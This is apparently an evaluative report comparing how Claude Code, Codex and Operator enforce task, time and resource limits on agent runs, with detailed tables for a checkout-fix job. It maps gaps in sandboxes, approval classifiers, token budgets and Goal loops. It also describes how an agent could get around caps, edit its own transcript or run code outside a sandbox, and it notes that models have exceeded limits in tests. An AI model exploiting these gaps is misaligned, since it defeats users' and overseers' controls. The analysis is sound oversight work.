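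The checklist below combines these limits with those on the task and on time. A configuration may enforce a limit, only state it, or lack it. To count as enforced, a limit must meet all five conditions for a checkable limit, with only the user able to raise it.

| Part | Limit for the checkout job | What upholds it | Evidence after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task:** completion | All saved checkout tests pass, and the public API answers a fixed set of requests as before | A program outside the agent's reach; the user reviews any differences in the answers | Test results and both sets of answers |
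| **Task:** files and commands | Edit only the checkout service; run only search tools and the test command | Sandbox and approval rule | Log of actions, including blocked ones |
| **Task:** network and accounts | No connections and no credentials | Sandbox without stored keys | Blocked connections; list of keys present |
| **Task:** side effects | Only the patch, logs and temporary test files differ from the snapshot | Disposable copy of the project | Comparison with the snapshot |
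| **Task:** if blocked | Stop and report the cause | Instruction in the prompt | Closing message, checked against the log |
| **Time:** deadline | One hour by the clock, with a five-minute warning; resuming does not restart it | Software outside the container destroys it | Start, warning and stop times |
| **Time:** final check | 15 minutes | The checking program's timeout | The checking program's log |
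| **Time:** what remains | No processes, schedules or open session; one handover note if the job is unfinished, which only the user can pass on | Software destroys the container and deletes the session | List of processes and schedules; record of the deletion; any later prompt |
| **Time:** merging | Only the user merges the patch | The agent has no credentials for the shared project | Version history |
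| **Resources:** tokens | 2 million in total for all agents, including cached input and hidden reasoning | Harness reserves the maximum for each call before it starts | The provider's usage record |
| **Resources:** money | $20 in total at list prices | Shared budget outside the model | Usage record and price list |
| **Resources:** subagents | At most five, none of which may start others; all use the same pool | Harness refuses to start more | Log showing which agent started which |
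| **Resources:** computing | Four processors, 8 GB of memory and 20 GB of disk space | Container settings | Container's usage record |
| **Resources:** outside services | No paid services apart from the model | No credentials, and no network access for commands | Account bills |
| **Resources:** resuming and increases | Earlier use still counts; only the user can raise a total | Harness keeps the running total; the agent cannot change the settings | Log of every pause and increase |

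## Claude Code measured against the criteria

Claude Code has controls for most of the limits in the checkout checklist, but few are on by default. Permission modes determine which actions need approval, a sandbox can restrict what shell commands access, and a few command-line flags limit how much a run may do or spend. Whether Claude Code works as a bounded service depends on which of these controls are set.

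### What each permission mode lets through

Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists six modes, which differ in what the agent may do without asking.

| Mode | What runs without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading files and read-only commands | The user approves or refuses each one |
| Accept edits | The same, plus file edits and common file commands (including deletion) inside the project | The user approves or refuses each one |
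| Plan | Reading, plus shell commands that a second model approves | Edits wait until the user approves a plan |
| Auto | Reading, file edits inside the project, and whatever a second model lets through | The second model blocks them |
| Don't ask | Reading, plus actions that a rule already allows | Claude Code refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything | A few actions still need approval |

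Users can add their own rules to any mode. A deny rule blocks a matching action even in bypass mode. An allow rule lets a matching action run without a prompt in Manual mode, but makes no difference in bypass mode, where nearly everything already runs without one.

In bypass mode, Claude Code still requires approval for a few things, including commands to delete the user's home directory or another critical location. In a terminal, it refuses the deletion if the user doesn't answer the prompt within two minutes, so that the agent can carry on while the user is away. Anthropic warns that this check misses some commands. Since version 2.1.311, users can switch it off with the variable CLAUDE_CODE_EVEN_MORE_DANGEROUSLY_SKIP_PERMISSIONS.

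### The change of default

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) described Claude Code as requiring users to approve each action manually by default. Later that year, auto mode became the starting mode on most subscription plans, and from version 2.1.283 it became the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor. As of version 2.1.302, scripted runs, which a program can start with nobody watching, begin in Manual mode. In these runs, Claude Code refuses any action that needs approval unless someone has set up another way to approve it. To know what the default allowed in a particular run, a reader therefore needs the version number and how the run started.

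According to Anthropic, a separate classifier model reviews actions before they run and blocks anything that goes beyond the user's request, targets unrecognised infrastructure or seems driven by hostile content the agent has read.

Claude Code applies the user's rules first, and reads and ordinary edits inside the project skip the classifier's review. In the standard setup, the classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, apart from simple lookups. Claude Code removes the results of those calls, so hidden instructions in a web page can't reach the classifier directly.

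The classifier's default rules forbid deleting or disabling a test that guards security, such as a login check, but not a test of the checkout job's tax calculation. If the agent empties the tax test with its editing tool, the classifier doesn't check the edit at all. The default rules also block merging a pull request (a formal proposal to merge a change) that no human has approved, but they let the agent push its work to any ordinary branch of the project's repository, including the main one. The agent could therefore put its patch into the main version of the shop without anybody's approval, unless the server that hosts the code has its own protection.

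Users can close some of these gaps by stating limits in the conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier treats that as a reason to block pushes, and the agent can't lift the ban by deciding that its work is ready. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation, not from a stored rule, so it may lose the ban when the harness shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

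After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the user has to decide. In a scripted run with no way to ask the user, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

The classifier can stop an action, so it is more than a stated limit, but it doesn't meet the five conditions for a checkable one. Two people with the same log could disagree about whether a command went beyond the user's request. The classifier can also approve changes to protected files, including some of Claude Code's own settings, so another model may loosen a limit. The review probably prevents a good deal of harm, and it isn't subject to the fatigue that affects people who approve many actions. But an outsider still has to trust the classifier's judgement instead of checking a limit, and Anthropic says that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety.

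### What the sandbox covers

The sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, the operating system restricts the shell commands the agent runs and any processes those commands start. According to Anthropic, it does not cover the built-in tools for files and web pages, connected tool servers that run on the user's machine, or hooks, which are scripts that Claude Code runs at set points. Permission rules cover the built-in tools instead. The sandbox works on macOS, Linux and the Linux layer in Windows, but not on Windows itself.

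Sandboxed commands can write only to the project, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. They can read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys, unless somebody lists those files as off limits. Their network traffic must pass through a proxy, a program that checks each address against a list of allowed hosts. This list starts empty.

The sandbox gives a firmer limit than approval because it restricts what a command can do when it runs. Even a harmless-sounding command like "Run the checkout tests" executes code the agent has just written, and that code could read the user's keys and send them somewhere. A rule that allows the test command would allow this too. A sandbox without network access stops the code from sending the keys out, even if it can read them.

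Commands can still run outside the sandbox. If a required program is missing or the system is unsupported, Claude Code by default runs commands without a sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may retry it outside. In Manual and accept-edits modes, the user decides whether to allow the retry; in auto mode, the classifier decides; in don't-ask mode, Claude Code refuses it; and in bypass mode, the command runs. An allow rule for the command normally approves the retry too. A user who has allowed the test command has therefore also allowed the agent to run its own code with the user's full access.

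Two settings disable these fallbacks. `failIfUnavailable` stops Claude Code from starting when the sandbox can't start, and setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false makes it ignore requests to retry commands outside the sandbox. A third setting, `allowManagedDomainsOnly`, restricts sandboxed commands to network hosts that an administrator has approved.

Commands on a list called `excludedCommands` still run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, an earlier version of the guidance, stated that developers could always add to that list, whatever their administrator wanted. By October 2026, Claude Code ignored additions in a project's own files if an administrator had forbidden retries outside the sandbox, but developers could still add commands in their personal settings. According to the newer guidance, the sandbox also blocks writes to the settings files,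 so a sandboxed command can't widen its own access for the next run.

### Steps, money and time

Claude Code can limit steps and spending only in scripted runs, and neither limit is on by default. The flag `--max-turns` limits the number of steps the agent may take, and `--max-budget-usd` ends the run when its estimated spending reaches a given amount. Anthropic's command-line reference has no flag for clock time, so something outside Claude Code, such as the program that starts the run, has to impose a time limit.

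The spending limit is useful but loose. Claude Code estimates the cost on the user's machine, and the estimate can differ from the bill. Spending can also exceed the limit, and Anthropic advises users to leave headroom. Money spent before a session resumed doesn't count toward the limit.

An interactive session has neither limit. It continues until the agent sends its closing message, the user interrupts, or the account runs out of credit or reaches its usage limit. Reaching the usage limit may only pause the session, which can wait for the limit to reset and then continue by itself.

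Spending by subagents counts toward the cap. Once a run reaches it, Claude Code starts no new subagents and stops those still working in the background. According to the guide site claudefa.st, subagents have been able to start further subagents since June 2026, up to five levels deep. This doesn't limit how many subagents each agent can start. If every agent started five others, five levels would contain 3,905 subagents.

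Subagents are still subject to the permission system. In auto mode, the classifier reviews a subagent's task before it starts, applies the usual checks to its actions, and reviews its work and report at the end. If the classifier flags the report, the main agent still receives it, with a warning attached.

### Goals and schedules

A user can set Claude Code a goal, and a second model checks after each run whether it has been met. Anthropic suggests bounding the work by adding a clause such as "or stop after 20 turns". This is a stated limit, because no software stops the agent at the twentieth run. The agent reports how many runs it has done, and the second model judges from the conversation whether it should stop. The clause also becomes part of the goal's condition, so an agent that stops after 20 runs may have met its goal as written without finishing the job.

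When a session is resumed, Claude Code restores an unfinished goal but resets its counts of runs, time and tokens. Setting the goal in a scripted run limits the work more firmly, because the whole loop happens in one invocation and a single dollar cap should cover it.

Auto mode removes most of the prompts within a run, and a goal removes the prompts between runs. With both on, a person may not need to act until the goal is met or something breaks.

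Scheduling can keep an agent restarting for even longer. The `/loop` command repeats a prompt within an open session, and recurring loops expire after seven days, according to jc-aiwiki.pages.dev's notes on the official documentation. At the shortest interval of one minute, a loop could run its prompt 10,080 times before expiring. Users can also schedule tasks in the desktop app or in Anthropic's cloud, where the schedule survives a restart. Cloud tasks run at most once an hour, without permission prompts. An hourly task would run 8,760 times in a year if nobody stopped it.

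The seven-day expiry is the only one of these limits that is on by default and ends a series of runs without relying on anyone's judgement. It is a sensible default, but a week of unattended work is a long time for a one-hour job like the checkout fix.

### How long runs last in practice

Anthropic's February study drew on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. For Claude Code, the researchers measured how long each run lasted, from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

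The median run lasted about 45 seconds, a figure that had barely changed in months. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. It rose smoothly instead of jumping when new models came out, which Anthropic takes as a sign that better models were not the only cause. Users may have come to trust the product more or given it more ambitious work. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks or because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work.

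A one-hour deadline would thus have interrupted fewer than one run in a thousand. Most users would lose little by having a deadline, but this doesn't show that Claude Code has one. Short runs also don't imply short jobs, since a goal can join many runs together and subagents can fit more work into each run. Run length is also different from METR's time horizon.

The study also tracked how closely people supervised the agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of runs compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. People who reach 750 sessions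 are also an unusual group, and some may have preferred automatic approval from the start.

Manual approval was a weak limit even while it was still the default, because users could turn it off, and experienced users did so in a large share of their sessions.

A different part of the study sampled 998,481 individual actions by agents outside Claude Code. About 80% of the actions came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 0.8% seemed irreversible. That share is low, but it is one action in 125, and a long run can contain hundreds of actions. These agents did many kinds of work, so the rate for coding alone could be higher or lower.

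All of this evidence comes from the company that makes the product, and nobody outside the company can repeat the analysis. A Claude model did the classifying, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the results against the underlying data. The model often detected human involvement where there was none, so the true share of supervised actions is probably lower than the study's figures.

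A later Anthropic study covers about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026. According to the study, users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code, but that average doesn't show how long single runs last. Both studies ended before auto mode became the default, so the share of sessions that run without manual approval is probably much higher now.

### Three configurations and the checkout job

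The *default* configuration is an interactive terminal session in version 2.1.283 or later, in auto mode and with the sandbox off.

The *strict* configuration is a scripted run that an administrator starts under centrally managed settings. These settings require the sandbox, prevent commands from running outside it, allow no network hosts and hide listed credentials. They also forbid edits to the tests and to every part of the project except the checkout service. These edit restrictions apply to both the agent's editing tool and its sandboxed commands. The run starts in don't-ask mode. The agent has tools only for reading, editing and running commands, and it can run only the test command and read-only commands. A hook runs the saved tests whenever the agent tries to stop.

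The administrator adds four flags. One caps steps, another caps spending, and a third keeps Claude Code from saving the session, so nobody can resume it. The fourth, `--restricted`, makes Claude Code ignore the developer's personal settings and the project's, including any excluded commands listed there. Without a saved session there is no transcript on disk, so the administrator has to store the run's output as Claude Code produces it.

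The *prompts off* configuration is an interactive session in bypass mode, with no sandbox or container.

In each case, we assume the user puts the whole checklist in the prompt, so every limit is at least stated. "Reviewed" means the classifier may also block an action that breaks the limit. The final check and the limits on processors and memory don't appear because they depend on the user's own checking program and container, not on Claude Code's settings.

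| Part | Default | Strict | Prompts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Task:** completion | Stated | Enforced by the hook | Stated |
| **Task:** files and commands | Reviewed, except edits inside the project | Enforced | Stated |
| **Task:** network and accounts | Reviewed | Enforced, if the list of credentials is complete | Stated |
| **Task:** side effects | Reviewed | Partly enforced: few places to write, but no disposable copy | Stated |
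| **Task:** if blocked | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| **Time:** deadline | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| **Time:** what remains | Reviewed | Partly enforced: no saved session or schedules, but processes may remain | Stated |
| **Time:** merging | Reviewed | Enforced | Stated |
| **Resources:** tokens | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| **Resources:** money | Stated | Enforced, though spending can pass the cap | Stated |
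| **Resources:** subagents | Reviewed | Enforced: none | Stated |
| **Resources:** outside services | Reviewed | Enforced | Stated |
| **Resources:** resuming and increases | Stated | Enforced | Stated |

These verdicts are based on Anthropic's documentation of the controls. An outsider who wants to rely on the strict column should first try to bypass the controls it covers.

Claude Code's default configuration is not a bounded service because it enforces none of the 13 limits. No reviewer checks its use of time, tokens or money. Only another model's judgement keeps it to its task, which matters because Claude models have gone beyond their limits in tests. Most default runs will still end within minutes and do what the user asked, but this depends on the model's behaviour and the user's supervision.

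Claude Code keeps its transcripts in ordinary files, so the log is unreliable in bypass mode, where prompts are off and the agent can edit those files. The classifier blocks such edits in auto mode, and the sandbox stops shell commands from making them.

Running the agent in a container changes this verdict. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only inside a container, a virtual machine or a similar boundary. If the container is disposable, holds no keys and gives commands no network access, and software destroys it after an hour, the agent has enforced limits on time, side effects and accounts. It would be more bounded than the default configuration, even though nobody approves its actions. Its spending would still need a cap, which a scripted run can provide.

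The strict configuration enforces eight limits fully and two in part. A bounded service needs a deadline and limits on purpose, permitted actions and resources, and this configuration lacks only the deadline. The administrator can supply one by running the job in a disposable container that outside software destroys after an hour, which also removes leftover processes and unwanted changes to the project. With that addition, Claude Code qualifies as a bounded service for the checkout job, limited to one hour and $20 plus some overshoot. The limit on tokens and the instruction to report honestly when blocked are still stated but not enforced.

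The drawback is that the agent can't look up documentation, install a missing package or ask a question. This may be acceptable for the checkout job, because the code and tests are already there. On many other jobs, the agent would stop early and report that it was stuck.

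## Codex measured against the criteria

Codex relies on its sandbox, while Claude Code by default relies on a second model. The sandbox is on from the start, so Codex has fairly firm limits on where it can act. Its limits on time and resources are much weaker, especially when a user sets a Goal, which has Codex pursue one objective over many runs.

### Sandbox modes and approval policies

Two settings control Codex on a user's own computer. The sandbox mode determines what the agent is able to do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Sandbox* describes three modes:

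| Sandbox mode | What the agent can do without approval |
|---|---|
| Read-only | Read files |
| Workspace-write | Read files, edit the project and run routine commands there |
| Full access (`danger-full-access`) | Anything the user's account can do, including using the network |

The sandbox covers the agent's commands and any programs those commands start. Web search, connected apps and outside tool servers have separate controls. Codex requires approval for any outside tool labelled destructive, but this works only if the tool's maker labelled it correctly.

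OpenAI's documentation lists three common approval policies. Under *on-request*, the agent works inside the sandbox and asks for approval when it needs to go beyond it. Under *never*, it doesn't ask. Under *untrusted*, it asked before running any command outside a known-safe list, even if the sandbox would have contained the command. *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (Crosley, 2026) found, by testing the next release, that OpenAI had retired this policy in version 0.149.0 on August 20, 2026. Codex now won't start if its settings select *untrusted*, although OpenAI's security documentation still listed it as an option five days after the policy was retired.

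The names of the remaining policies are a little misleading. "Never", combined with a workspace-write sandbox, means nobody can widen the agent's access during the run, though it sounds like the riskiest choice. "On-request" lets the model decide when to ask, according to OpenAI's *示例配置*, a sample settings file. This is safe enough inside a sandbox, which blocks the action if the model doesn't ask. With full access there is no sandbox to leave, so most prompts disappear.

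Users can also write rules that allow, forbid or require approval for particular commands outside the sandbox. An "allow" rule lets a matching command run there without a prompt. If a user allows the checkout test command, code the agent wrote can run with the user's full access, as it can under a similar rule in Claude Code.

### What the defaults allow

According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex recommends a preset called Auto in folders under version control and read-only in other folders. Auto works quite differently from Claude Code's auto mode, despite the similar name. It combines workspace-write with on-request, and the user answers the requests.

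Under Auto, commands can write only to the project and temporary folders, and they have no network access. The project's version history and Codex settings stay read-only, so the agent can't commit its patch or loosen those settings for the next run unless the user lets it work outside the sandbox.

The limits on reading are much looser. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that, by default, Codex can read files almost anywhere on the computer. Commands also inherit the user's environment variables, which are settings that programs pass to one another. These include variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names, because the filter that would remove them is off. An agent that lacks a credential it needs may well find one, though its commands can't send it over the network.

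Wiesen, an engineer at OpenAI, also describes a network block that would have been easy to mistake for an enforced limit. The first Windows sandbox changed the network settings that ordinary programs read, so that their connections failed. A program that ignored those settings could still connect, and Wiesen calls the protection "advisory". The redesigned version, which needs an administrator's permission to set up, runs commands under a separate Windows account and uses the firewall to block that account's outgoing connections. OpenAI's settings still list an "unelevated" option, so an outsider can't tell whether the block was enforced in a given run without knowing which version it used.

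The sandbox's behavior also depends on the Codex release. Vaughan's *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026) reports that before version 0.150.0, the Linux and Windows sandboxes allowed access to some files when Codex couldn't determine whether its policy permitted it. They now block that access. Version 0.170.0, released on November 18, 2026, fixed a fault that made child threads, the sessions in which subagents work, lose existing sandbox restrictions. Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists the fix but not how often the fault had occurred. Testers should therefore include a subagent when they test the sandbox, and repeat the test after an update.

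With auto-review, users can send approval requests to a second model. OpenAI's permissions guide, *权限*, says that changing the reviewer does not widen the sandbox. The reviewer checks only actions that already need approval, such as a blocked network request. It denies those it rates as critical risks and requires stronger evidence of the user's permission for high-risk ones. If the review fails or times out, the action doesn't run.

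The reviewer's judgement is no easier to check than that of Claude Code's classifier, but less depends on it. A bad command that the classifier misses runs with the user's full access in Claude Code's default configuration, while a bad command that never reaches Codex's reviewer is still confined to the sandbox. The reviewer can do serious damage only by approving a request to leave the sandbox.

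### Codex cloud

Codex can also run on OpenAI's computers. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that a cloud thread works on a copy of the user's repository, which the user must first push to the code-hosting site GitHub. The thread runs in an isolated container, so it can't reach the user's own files.

Each cloud task has two phases. In the setup phase, the container can use the network to install the software the project needs, and any secrets configured for the environment are available. Codex then removes those secrets and starts the agent phase, which is offline by default. Users can give the agent full internet access or limit it to a list of sites.

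This arrangement suits the checkout job. Under Claude Code's strict configuration, the agent could not install a missing package, but in Codex cloud the packages are installed before the agent starts. If the agent needs another package halfway through, it still has to stop or ask for wider access. It also has no stored keys to find, unless the setup copied one into a file.

Cloud use therefore sets firmer limits on accounts and side effects than local use does. But running in a cloud container does not by itself limit the time or tokens that either phase can use.

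### How a Goal runs

OpenAI added Goals to the command-line program in version 0.128.0, at the end of April 2026. They have been on by default since version 0.133.0, according to *Goal Mode*.

A Goal begins when someone types `/goal` followed by an objective, such as making the checkout tests pass without changing public API behaviour. Codex stores this objective with the thread. Other threads in the same project don't share it, and it doesn't become a standing instruction. Codex also stores the Goal's budget, if it has one, a record of progress, and one of four states:

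- *Active:* Codex may continue without a new prompt.
- *Paused:* Codex waits for the user.
- *Complete:* the agent has judged that the objective is met.
- *Budget-limited:* Codex should summarise its progress and begin no new work.

The agent then works as it would on any prompt. Ordinarily its closing message would end the job, but with an active Goal, the harness checks whether it should start another run. According to OpenAI, it does so only if:

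- the previous run has ended and the thread has no other work pending;
- no message from the user is waiting;
- the Goal is still active and within any budget;
- the agent was not working only on a plan;
- the last automatic run included at least one tool call.

The final condition stops the agent from endlessly sending itself progress reports. If the user interrupts a run, Codex pauses the Goal. Shi, who examined the source code, describes the conditions as checks in the program, so the model's output alone cannot override them.

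If every condition holds, the harness starts a new run with a prompt that restates the objective. These conditions control when a run may start, but they don't limit the number of runs. An agent that runs the checkout tests once in each run, and fails them each time, can keep meeting the conditions indefinitely.

The prompt also includes an instruction for the agent to audit its work before marking the Goal complete. For the checkout job, that means checking the test results and evidence that the API still behaves as before. This is only a stated limit, since the software doesn't rerun the tests itself. In *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, Willison (2026) concluded that OpenAI had built the feature mainly from two prompts, one for continuing the work and one for when the budget is reached.

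### What happens at the budget

A Goal's token budget is optional, and none of the sample commands in OpenAI's guide sets one. Without a budget, the work ends when the agent declares it complete or gets stuck, when the user steps in, or when the account reaches its usage limit. The usage limit caps the total, but it depends on the user's plan rather than the job, and could be hundreds of times what the checkout fix needs.

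When a Goal has a token budget, Codex partly meets the criterion that software ends the work. According to 60ke's study of the source code, *OpenAI Codex /goal 源码级剖析*, Codex counts tokens after each tool call. When the total reaches the budget, the software changes the Goal's state to budget-limited and gives the model a second prompt, with instructions to stop substantive work, summarise what it has done and what is blocking it, and suggest a next step.

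The state change enforces a limit on further runs, because the harness won't start another one automatically. But the current run continues, and stopping it depends on the model following the instruction to wind down. *Goal Mode* therefore describes the budget as advisory.

Suppose the checkout agent's conversation is 100,000 tokens long when it reaches its budget of 2 million. If the agent writes its summary immediately, it will exceed the budget by perhaps 5 per cent. But the Goal's budget doesn't limit how many more steps it can take first. If it takes ten more steps to try one last fix, it will send over a million more tokens, counting cached input.

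Users can also set a stricter "rollout budget" in Codex's configuration file, separate from Goals. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* that the main agent and all its subagents share this budget. When it runs out, each agent finishes its current response, and the software then aborts that agent's run. Token use can therefore exceed the limit by at most one response per agent.

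The rollout budget is off by default, and OpenAI's sample settings file describes it as under development. It also resets when someone resumes a session, so earlier use no longer counts toward it.

Its tokens are weighted, which makes the total harder to interpret. In Vaughan's example, an output token counts as 1 and an uncached input token as 0.1. A run that reads a million new tokens and writes 100,000 would then use

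0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1 × 100,000 = 200,000

units of the budget. OpenAI's sample file sets both weights to 1, and the same run would then use 1.1 million. Anyone who reports a rollout budget should report the weights with it.

### What the agent decides for itself

The model can start a Goal and mark one complete, but only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a Goal or change its state to budget-limited. Codex therefore prevents the agent from lifting its own budget, as the criteria require. The model's ability to start Goals and its ability to mark them complete cause different problems.

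Because the model can start a Goal, a single prompt doesn't guarantee a single run. A user might ask for a fix and expect the agent to stop at its closing message, but if the agent has turned the request into a Goal, the harness can start the next run by itself. OpenAI's guide requires evidence before the model completes a Goal, but sets no such condition for starting one. The model might start a Goal only when a user clearly wants long-running work, but that would depend on its judgement, and only the user should be able to raise a limit on the number of runs. A budget on one Goal would also achieve little if the agent could mark that Goal complete and start another without a budget.

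Marking a Goal complete is less dangerous, because it ends work instead of prolonging it. The risk is that an agent can do so too early, for example after running only half the checkout tests, so an outsider should rely on the saved tests rather than the Goal's state.

The agent has always decided when to stop, since every run ends when the model sends a message. This rarely matters for a short job, but it matters more with a Goal because the same judgement decides whether the agent works for another minute or another day.

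### How OpenAI runs Codex internally

*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) includes parts of the Codex configuration that OpenAI's staff use. Administrators restrict staff to the read-only and workspace-write modes, and staff cannot override this restriction. OpenAI's 25-hour demonstration run, in which Codex built a design tool in an empty repository, would have broken this rule because Codex had full access.

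Codex has limited network access. It can reach a list of approved sites, is blocked from some others, such as the text-sharing site pastebin.com, and needs approval for unfamiliar ones. Web searches return results only from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces the chance that the agent reads hostile instructions on a live page. Auto-review handles requests to leave the sandbox, but rules let a few commands run outside it without approval, including ones for viewing proposed code changes and reading the logs of running systems.

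OpenAI also collects detailed logs of prompts, approval decisions, tool results and blocked connections. When security software reports unusual behaviour on a computer, an AI agent uses these logs to work out what the user asked for and what Codex did, then passes its analysis to the human security team. Such logs are much better evidence than Codex's closing message, particularly if they are stored on another machine. For users outside OpenAI, log export is off by default, and a command-line run with no network access can't send logs to an outside server.

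The configuration is stricter than the defaults in that it bans full access, but it is looser in some other respects. It lets Codex write anywhere in a staff member's development folder, whereas the default limits it to the current project. This is convenient for someone working on several related projects, but an agent asked to fix the checkout could edit an unrelated project without asking.

OpenAI describes no time limit or token budget in this configuration, so even its published example of careful use covers permitted actions and evidence but not time or resources. This fits with how heavily its researchers use AI, and a company may reasonably worry more about leaked code than about long runs.

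### Four configurations and the checkout job

The table below applies the checkout checklist to four local configurations. The first is a single prompt under the Auto preset, in a project under version control. The next two add a Goal to the same settings, one with a token budget and one without. The last is a single prompt with full access and the "never" policy, outside any container. As with Claude Code, the user has put the whole checklist in the prompt, so every limit is at least stated. None of the four uses the rollout budget, connected apps, outside tool servers or rules that let commands leave the sandbox.

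| Part | Single prompt, defaults | Goal with a budget | Goal without a budget | Full access, no approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Task:** completion | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| **Task:** files and commands | Partly enforced: edits stay in the project, but any command can run there | Partly enforced | Partly enforced | Stated |
| **Task:** network and accounts | Partly enforced: commands have no network, but can read keys | Partly enforced | Partly enforced | Stated |
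| **Task:** side effects | Partly enforced: few places to write, but no disposable copy | Partly enforced | Partly enforced | Stated |
| **Task:** if blocked | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| **Time:** deadline | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| **Time:** what remains | Partly enforced: the sandbox restricts new schedules, but the session stays saved | Partly enforced | Partly enforced | Stated |
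| **Time:** merging | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Stated |
| **Resources:** tokens | Stated | Partly enforced: no new automatic runs, but the current one can continue | Stated | Stated |
| **Resources:** money | Stated | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| **Resources:** subagents | Partly enforced: a cap on how many are open at once, not on the total | Partly enforced | Partly enforced | Stated |
| **Resources:** outside services | Enforced | Enforced | Enforced | Stated |
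| **Resources:** resuming and increases | Stated | Partly enforced: the agent can't lift the budget, but can start a Goal | Stated | Stated |

None of the four is a bounded service. By default, Codex fully enforces two of the 13 limits and partly enforces five, while Claude Code enforces none. But a Codex run can continue as long as the model keeps requesting tool calls, and no software stops it at a deadline or spending limit.

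Adding a Goal without a budget doesn't change any of the verdicts, but it makes the missing limits more important. A single prompt usually ends when the agent judges that it has done enough for now. A Goal removes that stopping point without adding a firm one. A budget helps and is worth setting for any Goal, though it doesn't guarantee that the work ends at the stated number.

With full access, every limit depends on the model's behavior. The agent could start another copy of Codex from the command line, with its own settings, to get around the cap on subagents. It could also alter the saved transcript, which its commands can't do under the default settings. A transcript that shows no violations therefore gives an outsider little evidence that none occurred.

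The desktop app makes it harder to impose a deadline from outside. Since November 10, 2026, when a user reopens the app after a quit or crash, it has automatically resumed eligible local chats that were active in the past 24 hours. After an update ten days earlier, the app had asked the user whether to resume. Software that ends a run by closing the app may therefore only postpone the rest of the work.

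A stricter configuration can meet the definition. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles, still in beta, that set read and write access for each folder. For the checkout job, a profile could make the project readable, allow edits only to the checkout service and hide the folders that contain keys. The user would set the approval policy to "never", turn off subagents and enable the rollout budget. The job would run from the command line in a container that outside software would destroy after an hour. A separate program would then run the saved tests on the patch.

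Codex's sandbox should stay on inside that container. The harness needs a network connection to reach the model, and without the sandbox the agent's commands could use the same connection. OpenAI warns that a malicious project could then send out anything in the container, including Codex's credentials.

With these settings, Codex qualifies as a bounded service for the checkout job, limited to one hour and the chosen token budget, plus the response in progress. Destroying the container also removes the saved session, so nobody can resume it with a fresh budget. The agent could still run commands other than the tests, but only inside the sandbox. The rollout budget is probably the weakest part, because OpenAI may change a feature still under development. A user should set a very low budget on a trial job and confirm that the run stops.

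## Operator measured against the criteria

Operator worked on other people's websites, where it could order food, send email and book tables. Its mistakes were often harder to undo than those of Claude Code and Codex, which mostly change files, and a user can restore those. OpenAI gave Operator several safeguards, but the most important ones relied on the model asking before it acted, and none set a deadline.

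### What Operator was and what replaced it

Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers, and the model received a new screenshot after each click, scroll or keystroke. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator could correct some of its own mistakes and handed control back to the user when it got stuck. It worked best on short, repeatable tasks and had trouble with slideshows and calendars.

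On July 17, 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with deep research, its tool for writing long reports from web sources, and called the result ChatGPT agent. In *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025), OpenAI promised to keep Operator's website running for "a few more weeks" but gave no closing date. The website has since closed, and OpenAI has withdrawn ChatGPT agent too. The help page *ChatGPT agent* now directs users to ChatGPT Work, released in July 2026, and to its cloud browser for tasks on websites. The cloud browser is Operator's closest successor, since it also clicks through websites on a remote computer.

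### Operator's safeguards

Operator's firmest limit was its remote browser, which kept the agent from accessing files on the user's computer. OpenAI also blocked some websites.

Requiring user confirmation was a weaker limit. In *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, Willison (2025) quoted the model's standing instructions, which Johann Rehberger had extracted. They required Operator to ask before the final step of any task with external side effects, such as a purchase, a deletion or an appointment, but not before intermediate steps like adding an item to a cart. OpenAI had also trained the model to ask. Under both the instructions and the training, the model itself judged whether a click was the final step, so confirmation was only a stated limit.

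Operator asked the user to take over the browser to enter logins and payment details, and OpenAI took no screenshots while the user typed. This safeguard also relied on the model, but Operator couldn't enter a card number it had never received. The protection was weaker on sites where the user had already saved a card.

On sensitive sites such as email services, a feature called watch mode paused Operator if the user became inactive or left the page. Software enforced this limit, but it could ensure only that someone was present, not that they were paying attention. A second model could pause a run if it detected a prompt injection (instructions planted on a web page to redirect the agent). OpenAI also trained Operator to refuse certain tasks, including bank transfers, stock trades and decisions on job applications.

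### Time and steps

OpenAI's launch post and system card gave no maximum run time or number of steps for Operator. The system card mentions a maximum of 400 steps only for a test of whether the model could acquire resources, such as rented processors.

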